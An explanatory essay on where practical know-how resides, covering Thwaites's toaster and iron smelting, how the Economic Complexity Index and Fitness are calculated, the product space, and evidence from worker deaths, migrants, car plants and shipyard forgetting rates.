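People who smelt iron as a craft provide better evidence of how much skill would have helped Thwaites, who attempted it once. Lee Sauder, an experienced blacksmith, and Skip Williams, an electrical engineer, have made iron since 1998 in bloomeries, small furnaces that produce a solid lump of iron called a bloom. The University of Kiel's *Lee Sauder and Skip Williams Smelt Iron* quotes their account of their first 11 smelts, in which the blooms were fist-sized at best and most contained too much carbon to forge. At L'Anse aux Meadows, a Norse site in Newfoundland, a team that included a working blacksmith also got more wrong than right on its first smelt, according to Wareham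 Forge's *Adventures in Early Iron Production*.

Sauder and Williams first tried to fix the problem by reducing the air flow. That didn't work, and they later found that much more air gave softer iron. They published their advice on air flow in 2002, six years before Thwaites began. Sauder says beginners usually fail because they don't blow hard enough, use bad ore or stop too soon. He and Williams have helped several frustrated smelters make their first good bloom, so some of the missing know-how is easy to pass on.

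Even after finding that advice, Thwaites would have had to tell it apart from bad advice, because Sauder found that much of the academic writing on smelting was inaccurate or wrong. Thwaites could not have done this by reading more of it. An AI system trained on the same texts would have the same difficulty unless it could learn from results in a furnace. Sauder and Williams also judge a smelt by how the furnace looks, sounds and smells, and Thwaites thought he would have needed an apprenticeship to do that. Sauder and Williams's *The management and exploitation of phosphorus in bloomery iron* puts Sauder's total at almost 300 smelts. Even long practice does not guarantee control. *The Wealden Iron Research Group Experimental Bloomery Furnace* (Herbert, 1999) reports that an English group had been experimenting for about 25 years and had made 7 lb of high-quality steel, yet found it "impossible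 to make iron to order".

Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009) quotes Thwaites as saying he would probably have succeeded with the old method after a few more tries. That seems fair, if a little optimistic. Good advice and some ore saved for a second attempt would have improved his odds. The microwave helped largely because a failed attempt took only half an hour, while a failure with the old method took a day and most of his materials.

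Information would have helped most with the heating element. Someone who knew about electrical heating could have checked that the wire was even and raised the voltage slowly, watching for a spot that glowed too brightly. A proven recipe might also have stopped the potato plastic from cracking. Thwaites knew where crude oil and rubber came from, but their owners would not let him have any. A better-informed maker might have wrapped the wires in cotton instead of rubber, as many early manufacturers did.

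Making steel for the spring required skill more than expensive equipment. In *Steelmaking in a tiny open furnace*, Wagner (2010) describes watching Sauder and two other smiths turn 675 g of mild steel rods into a 392 g lump of tool steel in about half an hour, using a clay furnace only 10 cm across inside. They started with bought steel, and a spring would have needed more work, but a team with their skills could probably have made Thwaites a pop-up mechanism.

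Thwaites's budget of about $1,837 would have bought 92 hours of such a team's work at $20 an hour, less than a fifth of what Cobb's suit took. If a smith, a jeweller, an electrician and a chemist had volunteered for nine months, as Thwaites in effect did, they could probably have made a toaster that toasted bread. It would have been closer to the first commercially successful electric toaster, which Edison's company launched in 1909, than to the one from Argos. Copying all 404 pieces of the Argos toaster would have meant making transistors and capacitors, as well as more than 100 materials, many of which need their own plant.

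Knowledge might not be the main limit on making a copy that exact. In a comment on his web page, Thwaites mentions a friend's short story about someone who has all the knowledge and skill needed to make a smartphone but is limited by how fast one body can move. Thwaites doubts that a lifetime would be long enough to make a smartphone or even a toaster. Extra workers would help such a person even if they added no knowledge, as in Smith's pin factory.

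## What export data reveal about a country's know-how

Thwaites found out what he lacked by trying to make something and failing. Economists can't run that test on a whole country, so they infer its know-how from the products it already exports.

### From exports to capabilities

A country that exports jet engines must have everything needed to make them, even if nobody can list it all. *Complexity of products* (2018) calls such an export a strong signal. The absence of an export is much weaker evidence that a country can't make the product, because the country may make it only for its own people, as it might with bread, or may have found something more profitable to sell.

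The inference also assumes that making a product requires much the same capabilities everywhere. Fritz and Manduca (2019), in *The Economic Complexity of US Metropolitan Areas*, call this a core assumption of the approach and say it is very difficult to test. The assumption looks doubtful for products with long supply chains. One country may assemble phones from imported chips while another also makes the chips, yet trade statistics record phone exports from both. Those exports are evidence only that each country can do its own part of the work.

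As a check that went beyond trade data, Hidalgo and Hausmann used US labour statistics to count the occupations that go into each product, then averaged the counts over each country's exports. Countries that exported more kinds of product also tended to export products that needed more occupations. The check covers only the human part of capabilities, and it assumes that every country makes a product with the same occupations as the US. They think the true gap between countries is wider than their figures suggest, because poorer countries often use more workers with fewer specialisms.

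### Calculating the Economic Complexity Index

Countries differ so much in size that raw export values are hard to compare. Economists therefore use revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which is a product's share of a country's exports divided by its share of world exports. If shirts make up 4% of a country's exports and 1% of the world's, the country's RCA in shirts is 4. The usual rule counts a country as an exporter of a product if its RCA is at least 1, and ignores how far above or below 1 it is. Each RCA also depends on everything else the country sells, so when the price of oil falls, an oil exporter's RCA in its other products rises even if its know-how hasn't changed.

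A country's diversity is the number of products it exports by this rule, and a product's ubiquity is the number of countries that export it. Neither count alone is enough to measure a country's capabilities. Hidalgo and Hausmann found that Malaysia and Pakistan each had a diversity of 104. But Malaysia's products were exported by an average of 18 countries and Pakistan's by 27.5, and the countries that exported the same products as Malaysia were more diversified than those that exported the same products as Pakistan. They concluded that Malaysia had more capabilities.

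The Economic Complexity Index (ECI) combines the two counts. An imaginary world of three countries and four products is enough to show how:

| | Engines | Machine tools | Shirts | Cocoa | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Country B | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Country C | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Ubiquity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | |

Hidalgo and Hausmann's original procedure, the Method of Reflections, alternates between averaging scores across countries and across products. Each country's starting score is its diversity, and each product's score is the average of its exporters' scores. This gives engines 3, machine tools 2.5, shirts 2.33 and cocoa 2. Each country then gets the average score of its exports, which is 2.61 for A, 2.42 for B and 2.17 for C. B and C started with the same score, but B now scores higher because it shares machine tools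 with the diversified country A.

Further rounds shrink the gaps until all three countries have the same score, about 2.43. The ECI is the pattern of gaps that shrinks most slowly. To find it, economists write one round of averaging as a matrix with a row and a column for each country:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

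Each entry is the chance of landing on the column's country after picking one of the row country's exports at random and then one of that product's exporters at random. It equals the sum of 1/ubiquity over the products the two countries share, divided by the row country's diversity. A and B share machine tools and shirts, so the entry in row A and column B is (1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.28.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a set of scores that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The first eigenvector here gives every country the same score, so it can't distinguish between them. The second has an eigenvalue of about 0.54 and scores of about 0.48 for A, 0.28 for B and −1 for C. These scores are the ECI. Another round of averaging would multiply each of them by 0.54 and leave their proportions unchanged. Analysts usually standardise the scores before publishing them, so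 that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.

The method puts B near A and C far below, even though B and C are equally diverse and cocoa is as rare as engines, because the scores depend on what else each product's exporters sell. A exports engines, and both A and B export machine tools. C exports cocoa and shares only shirts with the others, which every country sells. A product's score is the average of its exporters' scores, so engines get 0.48 and cocoa gets −1.

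The calculation uses no information about the products. If C exported airliners instead of cocoa, it would still score −1. The signs are arbitrary, because reversing all of them gives an equally valid eigenvector. Analysts must choose which end to call complex, and they normally pick the one with the more diversified countries.

### Clusters and a rival measure

Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2017) showed in *Interpreting Economic Complexity* that the ECI is mathematically equivalent to a standard way of cutting a network in two. The network links countries that export the same things, and rare products strengthen a link more than common ones. The method minimizes the total strength of the links it cuts while leaving two groups of reasonable size. In the example, the link between A and B has a strength of 0.83, while C's links to them are each 0.33, so the best cut separates C from the other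 two.

Mealy and colleagues point out that multiplying each country's raw ECI score by its diversity and adding the results always gives zero. In the example, 3 × 0.48 plus 2 × 0.28 cancels 2 × −1. This undermines the common description of the ECI as a measure of diversity. The two measures contain different information, although they can rise together, and do in trade data.

Mealy and colleagues also found that the trade data do not split countries cleanly into two groups. ECI scores rise without a clear gap, and countries at the top have more similar exports than countries at the bottom. A ranking of 146 countries would seem too precise if the index only sorted them into two groups, but it is better understood as a line on which countries with similar exports are close together. Explaining why countries at one end should have more know-how than those at the other requires a separate argument.

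The main rival to the ECI is Fitness, which Tacchella and colleagues proposed in 2012. *From Ecology to Finance (and Back?)* (2017) attributes the proposal partly to concern that the Method of Reflections might not converge. Using the second eigenvector solves that problem, but Fitness also treats products differently. According to Chacua and Hartog, the least competitive countries that export a product limit how complex it can be. In the formula, a product's complexity is 1 divided by the sum of 1/Fitness over its exporters, so one weak exporter lowers it a lot. A country's Fitness is the sum of its products' complexities, whereas the ECI takes an average.

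Fitness reverses the order of B and C in the example. If A's Fitness is 1, C's is 0.40 and B's is 0.25. C gets full credit for cocoa because no other country exports it, while B shares the credit for both of its products with other countries. This result is fragile, because Fitness would put C below B as well if a fourth country also exported just shirts and cocoa.

The measures usually disagree less in real data. Hidalgo and Stojkoski report that the alternatives tend to correlate strongly with the ECI, and Fritz and Manduca found that, for American regions, the choice of measure mattered less than the rule for deciding whether an industry was present. But Fitness favours countries that export many things, because it adds up the complexity of their products where the ECI averages it. Hidalgo and Stojkoski note that the ECI tends to be higher for small, somewhat specialised economies such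 as Singapore, Switzerland and Finland, and that Spain and Italy, which are larger and more diverse, are not necessarily as complex. A reader who wants to know how many difficult things a country can make has some reason to prefer Fitness.

### The product space

The same data can show which kinds of know-how go together. Relatedness is how similar two activities are in the capabilities they need, inferred from how often the same places do both. Hidalgo and colleagues measured it as proximity, which is the smaller of two probabilities. One is the probability that a country exports the first product given that it exports the second, and the other is the probability that it exports the second given that it exports the first.

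In the three-country example, every exporter of engines also exports machine tools, but only half of the exporters of machine tools export engines, so the proximity of the two is 0.5. Engines have a proximity of 0.33 to shirts and 0 to cocoa. Hidalgo and colleagues then measured how much of a new product's neighbourhood a country already occupies, which they call density. B exports everything that has any proximity to engines, so its density around engines is 1 (leaving engines themselves out of the sum). C exports only shirts from that neighbourhood, so its density is 0.33/0.83, or 0.4, and B looks better placed than C to start making engines.

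Hidalgo and colleagues calculated proximities for 775 products and drew them as a network, the product space. Most pairs of products are only weakly related, with 65% of the proximities below 0.2. Metal products, machinery and chemicals form a dense core. Fishing, farming and mining products are on the edges, and garments, textiles and electronics form separate clusters. Industrialised countries occupied the core, while sub-Saharan Africa exported few kinds of product, all far from the core.

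Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether proximity predicts what countries export next by looking at products in which a country's RCA was below 0.5 in 1990. For 79% of products, the countries that reached an RCA above 1 by 1995 had started with a higher density around the product than the countries that did not. Some of this gap may be unrelated to proximity, because a country that exports many products has a high density around nearly every product and may be better at adding new ones anyway.

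A second result is harder to explain that way. Countries almost never developed a new product within five years if the closest product they already exported had a proximity of 0.1 to it, but they did so about 15% of the time if the proximity was 0.8. Relatedness is therefore an advantage, but most countries with a very close product still did not develop the new one in that time.

Hidalgo and colleagues also simulated what would happen if countries repeatedly moved into every product within a certain proximity. When countries could move to products at a proximity of 0.55, most eventually reached the richest products. When they could move only to products at 0.65 or above, most made little progress. At 0.6, South Korea filled the core after four rounds, while Chile spread very slowly. The exact threshold depends on a fixed map, whereas real products change, but the simulation shows how a country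 can run out of nearby products. This resembles the quiescence trap in the Scrabble model, where a new capability is of little use to a country that lacks most of the others.

Proximity does not show why the same countries tend to export two products. Two fruits may need the same climate, two metals may come from the same ore, and two machines may need the same engineers. Of these, only the engineers' skills are know-how in the ordinary sense. Governments can still use the map. Chacua and Hartog report that in Namibia it pointed to green hydrogen, food processing and mining services, which could build on what the country already had. They warn against using such measures alone, partly because a country that only ever moves to related products may find it hard to move into anything else.

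### A derivation from capabilities

Hidalgo and Stojkoski accept that the ECI sorts countries into groups. In the revised version of their paper, they try to show that, under certain conditions, these groups separate countries with more capabilities from those with fewer.

The simplest model has one capability. A country has it with probability r, and a product needs it with probability q. Production fails when the product needs the capability and the country lacks it, so output is proportional to 1 − q(1 − r). For example, one country might have r = 0.9 and another r = 0.3, while a demanding product has q = 0.8 and an easy one q = 0.2. If output is scaled to equal 1 when production never fails, the more capable country produces 0.92 of the demanding product and 0.98 of the easy one, while the other country produces 0.44 and 0.86.

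The capable country makes more of both products, but its lead is larger in the demanding one. Its RCA is about 1.14 in the demanding product and 0.90 in the easy one, compared with about 0.80 and 1.15 for the less capable country. Each country has an RCA above 1 in only one product, so it counts as an exporter of only that product, and the index separates the two countries. Hidalgo and Stojkoski prove that, with more countries and products, the second eigenvector separates countries with above-average r from those with below-average r.

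They then simulated 100 economies, 1,000 activities and ten capabilities. When an economy's chance of having a capability, r, was the same for all ten capabilities, the ECI ranked the economies exactly by r. Diversity did not, because it peaked at an r of about 0.8. The most capable economies specialised in the most demanding activities and so counted as exporters of fewer things. This explains how an index of capabilities could differ from diversity, as Mealy and colleagues had shown the ECI does.

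The derivation holds only if capable countries' productivity advantage varies across products. If one country were twice as productive as another in every product, both would have the same export shares and every RCA would be 1, so the index could not distinguish them. The usual reading of complex exports also assumes that capable countries specialise in the more demanding activities. Hidalgo and Stojkoski give a production function under which they specialise in the less demanding ones. The index would still separate the two groups, but the usual reading would be backwards.

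The economic complexity index (ECI) also depends on capabilities occurring together to some extent, so that a country with one is likely to have others. Hidalgo and Stojkoski tested this by modelling each economy's capabilities as a mix of its general level and random numbers. The ECI still recovered the average level when the mix was 60% random, but not when it was around 65% random. They also modelled economies that had the same average level and differed only in which capabilities they had. They say it makes no sense to call one of these economies more complex than another.

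The shape of the product space is the best evidence that some countries have more capabilities across the board. In the simulations, a core of complex products surrounded by simpler ones appeared when capabilities tended to occur together, while a ring appeared when economies were equal but different. Real trade data have a core, unlike maps of scientific fields, which form rings. However, the product space and the complexity index come from the same export records, so this is a consistency check rather than an independent measure of capabilities.

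The derivation does not single out the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) as the only useful measure. When Hidalgo and Stojkoski gave the economies and activities different sizes and made 30% of output random noise, raw output no longer revealed capabilities, but the ECI and a measure based on the logarithm of revealed comparative advantage both revealed them fairly well.

### Rankings and growth

Chacua and Hartog give the 2024 scores for 146 countries, calculated by the Growth Lab:

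| Top five | ECI | Bottom five | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.69 | Nigeria | −2.26 |
| Switzerland | 1.58 | Republic of the Congo | −2.49 |
| Taiwan | 1.57 | Equatorial Guinea | −2.70 |
| South Korea | 1.56 | Democratic Republic of the Congo | −3.13 |
| Singapore | 1.45 | Chad | −3.52 |

Among 1,229 products ranked by complexity, photographic plates and film come first, followed by machinery for making semiconductors and electronics. Cocoa beans come last, just below tin ore. The ranking is based on which countries export each product, not on direct measurements of how hard it is to make.

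Richer countries tend to score higher on the index. In a chart from the Harvard Growth Lab (2024), the index accounts for 68% of the variation in income per head in 2021, after allowing for natural resources. This correlation alone does not show that know-how makes countries rich, because rich countries can also afford the schools, roads and laboratories that complex products need.

Growth is a better test because the exports are measured before the growth occurs. Hidalgo and Hausmann compared countries' growth between 1985 and 2005 with their complexity and income at the start of the period. They then repeated the comparison with the years divided into two or four shorter periods. Countries whose exports were more complex than their income would suggest tended to grow faster afterwards. The result held when they allowed for fixed differences between countries, and their measures predicted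 growth better than standard measures of how concentrated a country's exports are.

Hausmann and colleagues claimed in 2011, from data on 128 countries, that their measure predicted growth over a decade ten times as accurately as the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index, which is not built from exports. *Improving the Economic Complexity Index* (2017) compared more similar measures. Using data from 1973 to 2013 and periods of five, ten and twenty years, it tested the ECI, Fitness and a new measure called ECI+, which corrects a country's total exports for how difficult each product is to export. ECI+ predicted growth best in most of the tests, but new measures tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them.

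Several different formulas predict growth, which makes it more likely that exports contain real information about future growth. It also makes a formula's success at predicting growth weak evidence that it is better than the others or that it measures know-how. Low wages could also explain some of the growth, because countries with advanced exports and low incomes usually have low wages, which attract factories.

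Chacua and Hartog mention China, Vietnam and Poland, which all had high complexity for their incomes in the early 2000s and then grew for years. Such cases are more convincing when someone names them in advance, as Harvard's Growth Lab has now done. In *Vietnam and China poised to lead global growth*, it projects that Vietnam will have the fastest growth in income per head to 2034, with China close behind. The Growth Lab warns that trade tensions could disrupt this, so a wrong forecast would not by itself refute the theory.

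Within the United States the pattern has been less favourable. Fritz and Manduca found that metropolitan areas with higher complexity had higher incomes but suffered more in the Great Recession. Their data cover only 2007 to 2015, too short a period to learn much from about long-run growth.

### Services and sales at home

Data on goods exports omit most services and everything that people sell within their own country. A hospital may have a great deal of know-how without exporting anything. Users of the index hope that exports indirectly reflect some of this missing know-how, since a firm that makes complex machines also needs lawyers, banks and software.

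Fritz and Manduca avoided the problem by using employment data. Their figures cover about 125 million American workers in services and manufacturing, although they had to estimate 26 million of these from size ranges. They found the familiar pattern, in which large cities have both common and rare industries (Los Angeles makes both handbags and guided missiles), while less developed areas have only the common ones. Los Angeles, New York and Chicago ranked as the most complex. Industries that sell to other regions scored higher on average than those that serve local customers.

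Mealy and colleagues ran the same analysis on industries in British local authorities and occupations in American states. In both countries, places with a higher ECI had higher earnings or output per head, but the rankings of industries and occupations are odd if read as amounts of know-how. Among British industries, reinsurance and fund management rank highest and advertising ranks tenth, while iron and steel, cement and coal mining are in the bottom ten. Among American occupations, lawyers and judges rank first, and welders and millwrights are near the bottom.

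Advertising is unlikely to take more know-how than making steel, which Thwaites could not do. The index has more likely separated places that specialise in finance and professional services from places that specialise in industry. Both groups have many capabilities, but different ones. In the British data, places with a higher ECI were also less diverse, whereas among countries the ECI and diversity rise together. The ranking of countries is therefore easier to accept as a ranking of capabilities than the ranking of British districts, even though both use the same formula.

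### Amount and location

Even a perfect ranking would not show how much know-how a country has. An ECI of 0 means average, not zero know-how, so the scores can't be used to work out how many times more know-how Japan has than Chad. If every country doubled what it knew and export shares stayed the same, no score would change. A country's score can also fall without any loss of know-how there, because other countries have changed what they export.

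The index also does not show what the capabilities are. Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Complexity Unfolded*, used a different statistical model to extract separate hidden capabilities from the same kind of export data. Each capability appears as a group of products and the countries that tend to export them. These groups are more informative than a single score, but they still need interpreting. If a group consisted of garments, the shared capability might be skilled tailors, a good port or a trade agreement.

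Export data also don't show where in a country know-how is held. Japan's exports would look the same whether its know-how for semiconductor machinery were in the heads of a few engineers, in the working habits of one firm or in hundreds of suppliers. To tell these apart, researchers have to look inside the economy, for example at what happens when experienced workers leave. The difference matters for reproducing the know-how elsewhere, because hiring a few engineers is much easier than rebuilding hundreds of suppliers.

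## What happens when workers move, leave or are replaced

Employment records can help show where a country's know-how is held. If know-how is in workers' heads, it should move with them to their next job. If a team holds it jointly, a worker who leaves can take only part of it, and the remaining colleagues should be worse off. If know-how is in a firm's routines and machines, the firm should be able to replace its workers without losing much. There is some evidence for all three possibilities, and a lot depends on whether the firm is new or already running.

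### What new hires bring

A new firm has no routines, so at first its only know-how is what its workers bring. *The role of industry, occupation, and location specific knowledge in the survival* (Jara-Figueroa, Jun and colleagues, 2018) studies pioneer firms, the first in their industry in a region. It uses Brazilian social security records from 2002 to 2013, which cover about 97% of formal employment. Brazil had roughly 500,000 new firms a year, and fewer than 1% of them were pioneers. The main analysis covers 1,632 pioneers.

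Jara-Figueroa and colleagues looked at where each pioneer's first workers had been employed in the previous two years. They counted two industries as related if more workers moved between them than expected from the industries' size and growth, and did the same for occupations. Someone who drove for a farm and now drives for a shirt factory brings experience in the right occupation but from an unrelated industry. A shoe-stitcher who becomes the shirt factory's buyer brings experience from a related industry but in an unrelated occupation.

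About 60% of pioneer firms whose workers had no experience in a related industry survived for three years, compared with more than 85% of those whose workers had closely related experience. Some of that gap reflects other differences between the firms. After allowing for region, industry, size, pay and schooling, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues found that one standard deviation more industry experience raised the chance of survival by about five percentage points. Experience in a related occupation made no clear difference.

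The estimated effect of occupational experience on survival is the same size for pioneers as for other new firms, so their figures don't support their claim that it also matters for other new firms but not for pioneers. The effect is statistically significant for the other firms only because there were 284,369 of them. Industry experience did matter more for pioneers. One standard deviation more of it raised a pioneer's odds of survival by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, and another new firm's odds by only about 10%.

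Promising firms may simply find it easier to attract experienced people. To test this, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues used slumps in related industries elsewhere in Brazil as a sign that experienced workers would be looking for jobs, regardless of the local pioneer's quality. The results again suggested that industry experience made pioneers grow faster, but the estimate was imprecise and only just differed from zero. They did not run this test on survival.

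It is also unclear what the experienced workers knew. Hidalgo, who co-wrote the study, told MIT News that people who have worked in an industry know its suppliers, customers and competitors. A good garment salesperson may struggle to sell business software because she doesn't understand what the clients need or what her own engineers can build. So part of a worker's knowledge may be knowing particular people, which is of little use if those people are not there. The Swiss lift manufacturer Schindler seems to value this sort of knowledge. Hidalgo told Thought Economics that everyone who joins the company, even a future finance chief, spends six months on service calls.

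Even short visits may spread some know-how. In *Knowledge Diffusion in the Network of International Business Travel*, Coscia, Neffke and Hausmann (2020) used spending on corporate payment cards from 2011 to 2016 to estimate how many business travellers went from each country to every other. The data did not include travellers' industries, so they assumed that travellers matched the mix of firms at home. If 20% of Japan's firms made cars, for example, they assumed that 20% of its travellers worked in the car industry (Coscia, *The Effect of Shutting Down International Travels*). Doubling the number of visitors from an industry was associated with 6% to 14% growth in that industry in the country they visited. Business travel predicted this growth better than trade, foreign investment or migration did.

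People also travel to places where business is already growing, so Harvard Growth Lab's *What Would Happen if Business Travel Stopped?* compares pairs of countries with different visa rules. It argues that these rules affect the movement of people but not of money or data, so the extra growth must come from travel. The test is sensible, but countries that waive visas for each other often have close commercial ties as well.

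The larger claims need more caution because nobody has observed a change in travel on the scale they assume. Coscia estimates that German business travellers contribute 4.82% of world GDP, and the Harvard Growth Lab estimates that Denmark's economy is over a third larger than it would be if business travellers visited countries in proportion to population.

A business trip usually lasts days, while an apprentice needs years to learn a master's tacit knowledge. The Growth Lab also reports that ownership of foreign subsidiaries predicts business travel much better than trade does, so many of the travellers were probably managers and engineers visiting plants their company already owned. They may have solved a problem there without teaching anyone else how, in which case the trip combined know-how from two places but did not copy it.

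### What colleagues lose

People often leave a firm because it is doing badly, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their leaving. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths. Using German social security records from 1975 to 2011, they found about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees in which a worker had died. They excluded workers who had been in hospital or off sick for a long time in the previous five years, and compared the firms with similar ones in which nobody had died.

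When a worker died, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. This suggests that firms could not immediately hire someone just as good. Over five years, the extra pay came to about €4,241 per firm. Most of it went to people in the same occupation group as the person who died, and the effect was larger where the local market had few such workers. But when a manager or a highly specialised worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less.

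Suppose a workshop has two carpenters and only one person who can plan the jobs. If one carpenter dies, the other becomes more valuable because the firm still needs the work done. If the planner dies, everyone else becomes less productive. Kremer's model would predict the fall in other occupations' pay, since each worker in it is worth more alongside others who do their own steps well.

Jäger and colleagues then fitted a hiring model to these results and estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary. Employers surveyed usually report hiring and training costs of about a month's pay. The estimate also includes the cost of keeping the remaining staff, so it doesn't measure lost know-how alone. The researchers had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, so they couldn't measure how much output the firms lost. Larger firms might cope better,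 because they are more likely to employ someone else who can do the job.

*The Value of Complementary Co-workers* (Frank Neffke, 2019) used ten years of records on the education and jobs of millions of people in Sweden to study how colleagues affect each other's pay. Workers earned more when their colleagues' qualifications complemented their own and less when the qualifications were similar. This fits the German finding that people gained when a colleague in the same occupation died. The benefit of complementary colleagues grew over a career and helped to explain why large workplaces and large cities pay more. However, some of the benefit may come from the firm rather than the colleagues, because well-run firms may both pay more and choose better combinations of people.

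None of this shows that a team knows anything beyond what its members know separately. Linda Argote, Diane Liang and Richard Moreland tested that in an experiment published in 1995. They taught students to assemble a radio, either individually or in groups of three. A week later, groups of three had to build one from memory. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than those whose members had trained individually. They had learned who was good at what, which psychologists call transactive memory. In a follow-up experiment, people who had trained in groups lost the advantage when the researchers put them into new groups.

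Hidalgo cites laboratory experiments like these as evidence that knowledge exists in the network as well as in individuals. But a team's knowledge of who is good at what may be fairly easy to write down. Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky found in 2000 that people who had trained apart did about as well as those who had trained together if they received written information about one another's skills. Such a description would be much longer for a firm of 3,000 than for three people working on a radio, and it would soon be out of date.

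### One migrant or a hundred

Samuel Slater was 21 when he left England for the United States in 1789 with knowledge of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machinery. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had a machine. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut's blog post about Hidalgo's book, says that two Scotsmen who had seen Arkwright's system built it, but that it had flaws and they didn't know how to operate it. Brown could not properly produce yarn for cloth until Slater arrived and repaired his machinery. Brown then made money from the mill without learning the technology. Hidalgo thinks that Brown could not have built another mill if he had moved to California, but that Slater's apprentices could have.

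John Hughes, by contrast, took about a hundred people and seven shiploads of equipment to found the ironworks at Donetsk. Pig iron is in some ways a simpler product than cotton yarn, since workers only have to smelt the ore and pour the metal into moulds. The size of his party had more to do with the destination, which was an almost empty plain, whereas Brown could offer Slater money, a machine and local craftsmen. The same holds in Gomez-Lievano's calculation about the shoe entrepreneur, where one person's know-how is enough only if the place supplies the rest.

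After the Second World War, the United States brought over the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun with his whole team. Hidalgo says that Yachay, which wanted to excel at biotechnology, AI, robotics and aeronautics all at once, would have needed 300 ships on Hughes's model. He did not derive that number from anything, but the comparison is fair. Slater and Hughes are well known because they succeeded, so their stories don't show how many other skilled migrants failed. Hidalgo also concedes that nobody knows how Slater would have done had he stayed in England.

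### The second shift at a car plant

The evidence so far suggests that know-how is held more by people than by equipment. The best evidence to the contrary comes from a car plant where a large group of new workers took over a line that was already running. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) uses detailed records from this assembly plant, which was owned by a major carmaker. Chicago Booth reports that the count started in the first week the plant made more than 100 cars, after a few weeks of prototypes and training. Eight weeks later, average defects per car had fallen by more than 80%.

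The plant added a second shift seven weeks after that first week. The second shift's quality was close to the first shift's from the start, even though its workers had only watched the first shift for a week and had not taken part in the improvement. If the first shift's practice had reduced defects, the second shift should have started with many more of them.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that the plant's workers were important in acquiring the knowledge but did not retain most of it. When workers found the cause of a defect, managers could change the tool, the part or the instructions at that point on the line. The correction then helped whoever worked at that point next. *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer* (1996), an earlier study of a factory that added a second shift, had a similar result.

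The second shift, however, had watched skilled people do the same jobs on the same machines instead of starting from written records. The first shift, the engineers and the managers were also still there if something went wrong. The comparison therefore shows that the plant could add assembly workers without losing quality, but not that it could have replaced everybody at once.

Routines also work best while the product stays the same. *Organizational Responses to Product Cycles* (Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues, 2023) used daily records from another large carmaker and found that defects per vehicle jumped whenever the company introduced a new model. The company responded by training junior and middle-ranking employees to solve problems and promoting some of them. In Garicano's terms, a new model creates problems that production workers haven't seen before, so the plant needs more people who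 can solve them.

A plant's own inspections may miss some of the quality it loses when workers leave. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) followed mobile devices for four years after production. Devices made in weeks when more assembly workers quit were more likely to need repair later, even though they had passed the factory's checks. Levitt and colleagues measured defects found at the plant, so they could not have detected problems that appeared only after the product left it.

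The results from Brazil and the car plant can be reconciled. A pioneer firm depends on what its first workers already know, because it has nobody to watch and no corrected instructions to follow. By the time the car plant hired its second shift, much of what the first shift had learned had been built into the production line. This would also explain why industry experience mattered less for new firms whose industry was already in the region, since they could copy their neighbours or hire from them.

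### How fast organisations forget

Hidalgo's figure for forgetting, 3% to 6% a month, comes from research on the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. The yards' productivity rose by about 40% a year, which the economist Leonard Rapping attributed in 1965 to learning rather than to new technology or larger yards. Later researchers measured forgetting at the same yards.

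Researchers can estimate how fast experience fades even if a yard never stops building. Suppose two yards have each built 60 ships, one in the past month and the other a year ago. If the two are now equally productive, the older experience has kept its value. If experience fades by 5% a month, the second yard's 60 ships count as only about 32 recent ones, and it should build more slowly. Researchers look for the rate of fading that best fits the output of all the yards.

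In a passage that kingcnut quotes, Hidalgo writes that Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple calculated in 1990 that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month. Those rates would leave between 3% and 14% after a year. Peter Thompson later allowed for other factors and, according to Hidalgo, reduced the estimate to 3% to 6% a month. In the Financial Times' *How economies forget*, Hidalgo converts this to a loss of roughly 40% to 50% a year, although compounding the monthly rates gives 31% to 52%.

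Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives, which let him account for changes in the kinds of ship each yard built. He concluded that forgetting was much slower than earlier studies had reported and "may well be zero". Hidalgo's figure of 3% to 6% is therefore better treated as possible than as established.

Lockheed's L-1011 airliner attracted few orders, and the team building it kept changing. According to the Financial Times, the cost of making one rose from $20 million in 1975 to $29 million in 1982, although practice should have lowered it. Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found strong evidence that Lockheed's experience lost value over time. He also found that only some of it carried over from one generation of the aircraft to the next.

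*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes how Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski disputed the role of organisational forgetting in aircraft production costs. They compared the costs of the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 before and after strikes, and found that costs rose slightly around each strike, then soon returned to normal. They also built a model of MD-80 production that included strikes, parts shortages and the parts that airlines took from unfinished planes to repair their own. The model closely matched actual costs without including organisational forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked at McDonnell Douglas and knew the line well, but they had no figures for Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute.

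The strikes are better evidence against rapid forgetting than against Hidalgo's rate. In aircraft production, doubling a firm's experience has often cut costs by about 20%. If that applies here, losing 3% to 6% of experience a month during a two-month strike would raise costs by only 2% to 4%, which would be easy to mistake for the disruption of restarting. Losing 15% to 25% a month would raise them by 11% to 20%. Supervisors also kept building planes during the strikes, so the companies never stopped practising altogether.

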